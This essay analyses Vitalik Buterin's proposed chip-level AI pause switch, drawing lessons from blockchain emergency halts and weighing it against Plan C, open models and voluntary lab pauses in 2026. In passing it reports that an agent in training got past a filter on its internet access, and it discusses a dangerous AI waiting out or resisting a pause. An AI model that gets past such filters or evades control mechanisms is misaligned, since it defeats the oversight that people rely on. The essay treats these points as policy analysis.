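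THORChain defended its halt by saying that it had treated everyone alike and had never blacklisted the thief. Buterin defends his switch similarly. But a stop that applies to everyone can still favour the people who control it, if they use it when their own interests are at stake and not when other people's are. Device-independent signatures don't prevent this, though triggers that everyone has agreed on beforehand might.

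### Would the same safeguards work on chips?

**A pause could end by itself.** Chips could enforce Buterin's two-year limit by counting the weeks since their last signature and restarting after 104. A signer could stop them again the following Monday by refusing to sign, so the chips would also need a guaranteed period of running. But a dangerous AI, or an owner who wanted to evade the pause, would only have to wait. Letting the signers renew the pause would solve that, but renewals can become routine. Elem and Talmon give the example of Israel's state of emergency, which the country has renewed repeatedly since 1948.

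**A pause on chips could be designed so that it cannot seize or redirect anything.** Arbitrum's council could take control of a user's money because it could rewrite the contract. A component that only allows or blocks a chip's work could not take over a data centre, copy a model or hand one company's machines to another, and outsiders could confirm this if the design were open to inspection. Creditors would have no frozen property to claim, though a court might still order a signer to sign or to refuse. The drawback is that the signers couldn't delete a dangerous model, which would stay on its owner's disks, ready to run when the chips restarted. No one could lend the idle chips to hospitals, or to researchers trying to make the model safe.

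**Public logs.** Buterin's optional blockchain proof would put every permission on public record. Refusals are harder to log, because a missing signature could mean that the signer foresaw a catastrophe or that it lost its key. The treaty could require signers to explain a refusal in a signed statement within a day, but publishing that statement might show other developers how to build the dangerous system or reveal to a rogue AI what people knew about it. The chips would also depend on the blockchain working. A halt of a day or so would matter little if they needed only a weekly message, but if the chain split as Ethereum did, somebody would have to decide which chain's proofs the chips should accept.

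**Later ratification.** One signer might be able to stop the chips for only four weeks. They would then restart unless a larger assembly of states had signed an extension with its own key. This would combine the speed of a small group with the legitimacy of a large one, as Sui did. Four weeks seems realistic because broad decisions on blockchains take days to weeks. But the assembly might end a justified pause too soon, and voters can be bought. In September 2026 an attacker reportedly spent $20,199 on voting tokens for the Neutron blockchain and passed a proposal that gave the attacker control of two applications. Protos' *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* reports that initial losses were $9.5 million and that halts on Neutron and the neighbouring Cosmos Hub trapped about 80 percent of that amount. Buying a majority of governments would cost more, but those with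 small AI industries would have little to lose by selling their votes.

**Removal on a set date.** Balancer, a trading application, let its team pause some of its pools of money only for a fixed period after launch, much like the ten-year limit that manufacturers could build into each chip. When a thief attacked in November 2025, the team could pause the newer pools but not the older ones, whose period had run out. Elem and Talmon therefore suggest that such a power should end only after the system has passed set security tests. A chip can't detect whether the world has become safe, so somebody would have to certify it, and that person could keep the switch indefinitely by never doing so.

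The holders of an emergency power can also give it up early. After the emergency group at StakeWise, a service for earning interest on ether, recovered $20.7 million, its team started a vote to renounce the powers used in the recovery. The chip equivalent would be a final message, signed by all three bodies, that made every chip stop checking for signatures. Because nobody could reverse the message, it would be a convincing way to give up the power, but it would also let a thief with all three keys destroy the switch permanently.

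Blockchains keep running unless somebody acts to pause them, whereas Buterin's chips stop unless somebody acts to keep them running. Stopping by default risks accidental halts, but if the chips ran by default, an attacker could prevent a pause by blocking the stop message. That weakness is tolerable in a blockchain because its computers are useless when cut off from the network, but an AI chip can do plenty of work offline. Stopping is therefore probably the right default for a switch meant to halt something that may resist.

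Weekly permissions make the switch slow, however. Keyholders on blockchains typically act within half an hour, but a signer that sees danger on a Tuesday can't stop the chips until its last permission expires the following Monday. Shorter permissions would make the switch faster but leave less time to fix an accidental lapse. Designers could add an immediate stop order for any chip still receiving messages. But if one signer could issue that order, a thief who stole one key could halt the world's AI chips, which a thief couldn't do under weekly permissions alone.

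### The right to leave

After the 2016 fork, everyone who had already held ether owned the same amount on both chains, as Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork*. People who objected could sell the new coins, keep the old ones and go on under the old rules without anyone's permission, because anyone could run the open-source code. Leaving had drawbacks, since most developers and businesses stayed with the new chain. But the option to leave gave the people in charge a reason to be careful, and it makes the majority's consent easier to believe.

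Nobody could leave a worldwide chip regime this way. An owner can't copy an H100 the way they can copy software, and couldn't easily remove the component. If every large factory took part, owners would have no ordinary chips to buy instead.

Leaving a blockchain also affects those who stay differently from leaving a chip regime. When Ethereum Classic's supporters left, the people who stayed still got their money back, so both groups could have what they wanted. If a large country left the chip regime and trained a dangerous AI, the pause would fail for everybody. The switch therefore works only to the extent that its designers prevent participants from leaving. The blockchain record is weak evidence that people would accept such a switch, because the communities that tolerated an emergency council were free to leave.

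Buterin leaves two exits partly open, consumer hardware and small countries that refuse to join, and these are much of what a decentralist could like about the scheme. A treaty could add a third by letting a member withdraw after a year's notice and buy chips without the component. The member's existing chips would still need the weekly message, because a special release for one country would end the all-or-nothing property. The country would therefore depend on the signers until it had replaced its hardware, which would take several years and a great deal of money.

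## Would power be more widely spread without the switch?

If we judge consistency by comparing the switch with what would happen without it, the fact that it gives power to three signers and a few chip makers settles little, because somebody will have power over AI either way. Defenders of the switch expect that without it, the AI race will leave one company or state dominant, or end in a disaster after which governments take far wider powers. Opponents expect AI to spread, as most technologies have, and think a standing emergency control would hinder that.

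### Where the race could lead

Buterin sometimes explains his fear with geography. On the open Mongolian steppe, he says, people had to conquer or be conquered, and that mindset bred nearly everything people now consider dystopian government. He wants technology to make the world more like mountains and rivers, which are easier to defend. At best, the off switch gives people time to develop such technology before somebody seizes control, but it doesn't make defense easier by itself.

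In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expects one company to win the AI race if humans keep control of AI but nobody slows it down. The company might have an AI powerful enough to take over the world, or it might just dominate its market as Google dominates search, except that this market would include all the work people are now paid to do. The company's government would then take an interest, and might merge with the company, seize it or lose to it in a coup, none of which would leave ordinary people much say.

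This forecast holds only if a small lead grows into a large one, which is the danger Buterin described to 80,000 Hours. Suppose, for example, that doubling a developer's ability makes its progress four times as fast, and that one developer starts 10 percent ahead of another. By the time the follower's ability has grown tenfold, the leader's has grown a hundredfold. If progress were only exponential, the leader would still be 10 percent ahead.

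A pause that stops both developers leaves the 10 percent lead intact, and the gap widens again once the chips restart. The pause therefore only postpones domination unless something else changes in the meantime, though a small change could be enough. If the follower used the pause to cut the lead to 5 percent, the leader would be about twice as able at that later point, instead of 11 times as able. The developer in front has the least reason to accept a halt that gives others this chance. Conversely, Astral Codex Ten lists China's position behind America as a reason for Beijing to accept Plan A, since an enforced tie would favour China.

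Plan A aims to spread power as well as to slow AI down, and it forecasts about ten sizeable AI companies in three to six countries by 2035. Alexander contrasts this with a race between one or two countries that have about three big laboratories each. If the other nine companies each had only a quarter of the leader's compute, the minimum in the forecast, the leader would own 31 percent of the total, and at least four companies would have to combine to own a majority. In a two-country race with about six laboratories of equal size, it would also take four to own a majority. So the plan's benefit comes less from the number of companies than from the larger number of countries and the shared limit on AI ability, which keeps the leader from pulling away.

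Alexander doubts the benefit to individuals. He writes that when the United States tells a foreign company to block American users, the company always complies. Ten companies abroad wouldn't do much for people whose own government wanted to censor AI, unless those people knew how to get around the block.

Defenders of Buterin's switch can't use this forecast to support it, because the switch doesn't limit AI ability between emergencies, require anyone to publish research or give compute to smaller countries. It could stop one company from winning during the year or two that it lasts, but other policies would have to spread power more widely.

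### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument that freely spreading technology could lead to much tighter control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon by baking sand in a microwave oven.

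He hypothesises that continued progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't prevent nearly all crime, no body can reliably solve global problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy everything if they could. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true.

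The "freedom tag", the wearable recorder that Buterin cites, comes from Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Officers would check the recorder's feed when software flagged something suspicious. Bostrom uses the tag to show what prevention might require if any small group could devastate the world. He also warns that building the means for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use them, and he suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before such a system can operate. Buterin's three signers are a similar safeguard on a far less intrusive system.

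A defender of the switch can argue that a mild control now may spare people a terrible one later. If AI helped someone kill a tenth of humanity, voters who now object to a chip registry might accept almost any control. This is speculation, though it fits Higgs's account of how governments grow in crises.

However, the switch suits only some of Bostrom's cases. It could help when powerful states or companies push one another into danger, because they all need data centres. In the case that leads him to the tag, the dangerous means are in millions of homes, and Buterin's switch doesn't cover homes. If a model on a laptop could guide someone through making a pandemic virus, the signers couldn't stop it, and the pressure for something like the tag would be just as strong without the switch. A pause could only delay such models reaching laptops, which would be useful if people used the time for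 clean indoor air and faster vaccines, d/acc's alternative to watching everybody.

### Competition and resilience

Guillaume Verdon, who runs Extropic, has argued since he started promoting e/acc that people should fear a monopoly on AI above all, and that safety rules help today's leaders create one. He thinks that if many people and companies have powerful AI, they keep each other in check, and customers have a reason to reject unreliable systems. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) introduces his debate with Buterin that year as being about whether anybody can or should steer AI progress, and what open source and decentralisation mean for who benefits. Extropic builds AI hardware, so a chip-level switch could cost Verdon money, much as it could cost Nvidia.

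Buterin also fears monopoly, but he can answer that competitors check one another only while none gets far ahead, and that even evenly matched competitors aren't safe where attack is easier than defence. Verdon's side can fairly reply that the switch would turn off the competitors too, including any AI that people were using to defend themselves against the one that had gone wrong. And if the signers or the governments behind them became the danger, nobody else would have the compute to resist.

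The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more cautious case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agree that AI will change the world, but expect this to take decades because companies and institutions adopt new technology slowly, even when it improves fast. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it do. They think people can therefore keep control through ordinary means such as audits, access limits and human oversight, without first working out how to give a superintelligence the right goals.

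Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience over *non-proliferation*, meaning policies that limit how many people can get powerful AI. They think non-proliferation would be very hard to enforce, since the knowledge needed to build models is widespread. They also think it would leave society dependent on a few suppliers, so that one failure or theft could do enormous harm. Resilience means expecting some attacks and reducing the damage they do, for example through better cybersecurity, early warning and stronger institutions. They warn that drastic policies designed for superintelligence could make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, by concentrating power and weakening those defences.

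Anyone may buy chips and train models between emergencies, so the switch isn't strictly a non-proliferation policy. But the objection that it creates a single point of failure still fully applies, since one missing signature could stop nearly every data centre.

Narayanan and Kapoor's remedies are close to d/acc's, so their disagreement with Buterin is mostly about timing. He proposed the switch in case superintelligence arrives before the defences are ready. A defender of the switch can add that people can build resilience only if they survive the first disaster and learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a government which expects the worst will see emergencies everywhere, and that the switch would be most tempting when the evidence was weakest. Rapid progress since 2025 has hurt any argument that relies on AI staying weak, but it hurts theirs less because they rely on slow adoption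 and on people keeping control of what AI is allowed to do.

Drastic measures can also do irreversible harm. The agencies that enforce a pause may remain even if it ends on schedule, and people may die waiting for medicines it delayed. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would otherwise have found ways to prevent 1 percent of those deaths, and a pause delayed that by two years, about 1.2 million people would die who could have been saved. Counting only lives, a pause would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about one in 7,000. So the argument from delayed medicine is strong only against people who don't take extinction seriously. For a decentralist, the bigger worry is that the agencies would remain, which can't be measured in deaths.

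### Plan C, or trusting the right company

In late November 2026 Buterin criticised another way of keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, and his criticism is a useful test of his own proposal. He was responding to Alexander's essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that worried companies, employees and countries should stop building advanced AI now, whatever their rivals do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still likes a global deal such as Plan A best, but thinks it probably won't happen. Alexander also thinks that many of the futures that go well depend on a fallback he calls Plan C, and that SURA would ruin it.

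Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises Plan C in four steps:

1. Companies that care about alignment (making AI share human values) race ahead and widen their lead.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves. There may be only one such company by then.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. Just before the less careful companies catch up, they release it.

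Alexander puts the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent, and thinks a really good version of Plan C would have a better than 90 percent chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who debated him, found it wild to expect one side to solve alignment on its own with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz shares some of these doubts. He also thinks humanity could still lose everything after solving alignment, because nobody has a good plan for what to do with the resulting AI.

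Buterin, who has only "medium confidence" in his view, objects mainly on moral grounds. He quotes an old essay in which Alexander praised *asymmetric weapons*, those that work better for good people than for bad ones. Logical argument is asymmetric because true things are easier to prove, while violence works equally well for both. Buterin says that Plan C is functionally the same as the openly jingoistic wish for America to dominate AI. Both assume that "we" are the good side and should get the dangerous technology first, and if every side reasons that way, they all race.

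Buterin also attacks Plan C's practical assumptions, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). The plan needs an AI that people can align, a way to separate its abilities from its safety, and a leader that stays in control under intense pressure. If several companies tried it, each could treat the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, and decisions would move to a small circle of executives, advisers and officials. The companies' schemes for sharing the wealth mostly concern their own countries and give people elsewhere nothing they could enforce.

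EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) describes a version of Plan C in which the leading company would also halt its rivals worldwide. Buterin's own four steps include only a pause among the careful companies. A worldwide halt would make Plan C look much more like his switch.

### Do his objections apply to the switch?

The switch does well on Buterin's moral test, which asks people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. A company following Plan C stops others while it continues, but a switch that uses device-independent signatures would stop everybody, including the side that wanted the pause, so it would be a poor tool for Plan C. A leader might still try to use the switch after finishing its AI, if it could run that AI on exempt hardware or on chips without the component.

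The switch is a symmetric weapon by Alexander's definition, though, because refusing to sign works equally well for someone who has seen a real danger and someone who wants to hurt a rival economy. Buterin's 2025 essay, as quoted by Bitcoinist, urges people to build technology that keeps them safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". The three-signature rule meets that standard for starting a justified pause, because one honest signer is enough. It doesn't meet the standard for preventing a wrongful pause, which takes three honest signers.

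His complaint about a narrow circle also applies to the switch. Three international bodies would be a wider group than one company's board, but most people wouldn't choose them or be able to remove them. No one would compensate the countries that suffered most from a halt, so the people left out of the companies' wealth-sharing could lose out here too.

His practical objections are weaker against the switch, which doesn't require anybody to align a superintelligence or stay ahead in a race. It does require the signers to recognise the danger and the world to use the delay well. These are large assumptions, but if they are wrong, the world can lose a year or two of computing, whereas a mistake in Plan C could release a superintelligence that nobody can control.

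Buterin's objections therefore count most against a switch whose holders can exempt themselves, and somewhat against the version he specified. His later suggestion of a "transparent sandbox" applies similar thinking to a single AI model. It would physically divide the model's weights among several jurisdictions so that no single organisation had all of them. Each holder could presumably stop the model by withholding its part, without affecting other models.

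### Open models in 2026

Open-weight models are one way power could spread by itself. In 2026 they were slightly behind the leading closed models. Astral Codex Ten predicts that, if trends hold, they will match Claude Fable and the more dangerous Mythos, which Anthropic has kept from the public, within 6 to 12 months.

That is roughly the lead Habryka mentioned when he criticised Plan C. A company that stopped for a year to make its AI safe might find by the end that anyone could download an equally capable model. This is bad for Plan C but encouraging for people who expect AI to spread without help. Buterin leans towards their view. He sympathises with the makers of open models in China and elsewhere, and thinks wide access weakens closed companies' advantage and gives more people defensive tools.

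Measuring the gap in months can mislead, however, because a year's lag covers a growing difference in ability if progress speeds up. One test also found a gap that money or patience wouldn't have closed at the time. In a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, researchers describe asking AIs to work out how a material conducts heat, using a simulator that might have its physics wrong. When the physics was wrong, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their normal settings. The Claude 5.5 models were reliable at their highest setting, and open-weight models failed altogether. A single test can't establish the general gap, and Clark's company sells closed models.

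Open models are also a fragile source of decentralisation. They depend on a few Chinese companies spending billions on something they give away, while the Chinese government grows more sceptical. Someone who downloads a model gets a copy of somebody else's work, but not the data centres needed to build the next one. So the 2026 evidence shows that the use of AI is spreading quickly while only a few developers can build it. The switch would act mainly on those developers.

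### The voluntary pauses

During 2026, several companies paused training or withheld models without any global mechanism. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access, OpenAI announced a much wider stop covering its most capable models. Anthropic was also still voluntarily withholding Mythos.

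These pauses appeal to a decentralist because each company stopped only its own machines, no outsider gained lasting power over them, and the people who best understood the problem made the decision. The pauses also weaken the claim that competition makes restraint impossible.

But the pauses were short. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that by early December OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model. The pauses also followed problems that the companies had found in their own systems, and it is easier to stop for a few weeks to fix a fault than to stop for a year because of what a rival might build. None of the pauses obliged anyone else to wait. Not every delay was entirely the company's choice, either. By Alexander's account, companies "voluntarily" hold back models until they can satisfy the US government about cyber safeguards. This arrangement gives officials a good deal of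 selective power that no law spells out, and a fair comparison has to include it as part of the world without a switch.

Attempts to make restraint mutual made less progress. In March 2026, protesters asked the big AI companies to promise to stop if all the others did. Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 424* that Demis Hassabis had informally agreed in principle and that Anthropic was interested but hadn't committed. He thought the request was reasonable but very unlikely to succeed.

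Later, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. Their letter, which Mowshowitz quotes and endorses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace the whole frontier. The signatories asked for preparations, not an immediate slowdown. Buterin gives a similar reason for building a switch before anyone needs it, but the letter doesn't ask for his design, and better monitoring or a treaty might satisfy the signatories.

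### The beliefs behind the comparison

A decentralist could put the comparison this way. Let *D* be the chance that, without the switch, one group gains lasting control over everyone else, either by winning the race or by taking power after a disaster. Let *s* be the share of that chance which the switch removes, and *H* the chance that the switch itself leads to lasting control. The switch leaves power more widely spread if

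*s* × *D* > *H*

*s* can't be high unless several things go well. If there is a 60 percent chance that the signers act in time, a 60 percent chance that the pause then holds, and a 60 percent chance that the world uses it well, *s* is about 22 percent. With *D* at 20 percent, the switch would be worth building if its own chance of producing lasting control were below about 4 percent. With *D* at 2 percent, the limit would be about 0.4 percent, and given the record of emergency powers, it is hard to be confident that the risk is that low.

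Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, but people have published estimates for a related danger, human extinction. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance above 10 percent within a decade and said the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. These are personal judgements, and they concern extinction more than dictatorship. Someone could accept them and still think *D* is small, or reject them and still fear a company that controls most of the economy.

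How widely power would spread without the switch depends largely on whether a lead in AI helps the leader get further ahead. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts the usual picture of superintelligence. According to Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will at some point pass humans. He is right that Pinker's objection doesn't rule out further improvement, but the need to experiment may slow it. If each advance has to wait for slow experiments, followers have time to copy the leader, and a small lead may stay small.

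Buterin's argument partly supports Pinker's. He defended slower data-centre building by saying that much besides AI holds science back. If the same is true of AI research, a runaway winner is less likely, and so is the emergency that the switch is for. AI research may be different, since a program can test many ideas about software without waiting for cells to grow or factories to open. How widely power would be spread with and without the switch depends more on whether AI research is different than on anything in the design of the chips.

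People also disagree about how much warning there will be. If the danger is obvious to everyone, companies may stop voluntarily and governments may agree on a halt without a prepared switch, though perhaps too slowly. If there is no warning, the signers will keep signing and the switch won't be used. The switch is most useful when the signs are clear enough to convince one of three international bodies but too weak, or too costly to act on, to make every competitor stop.
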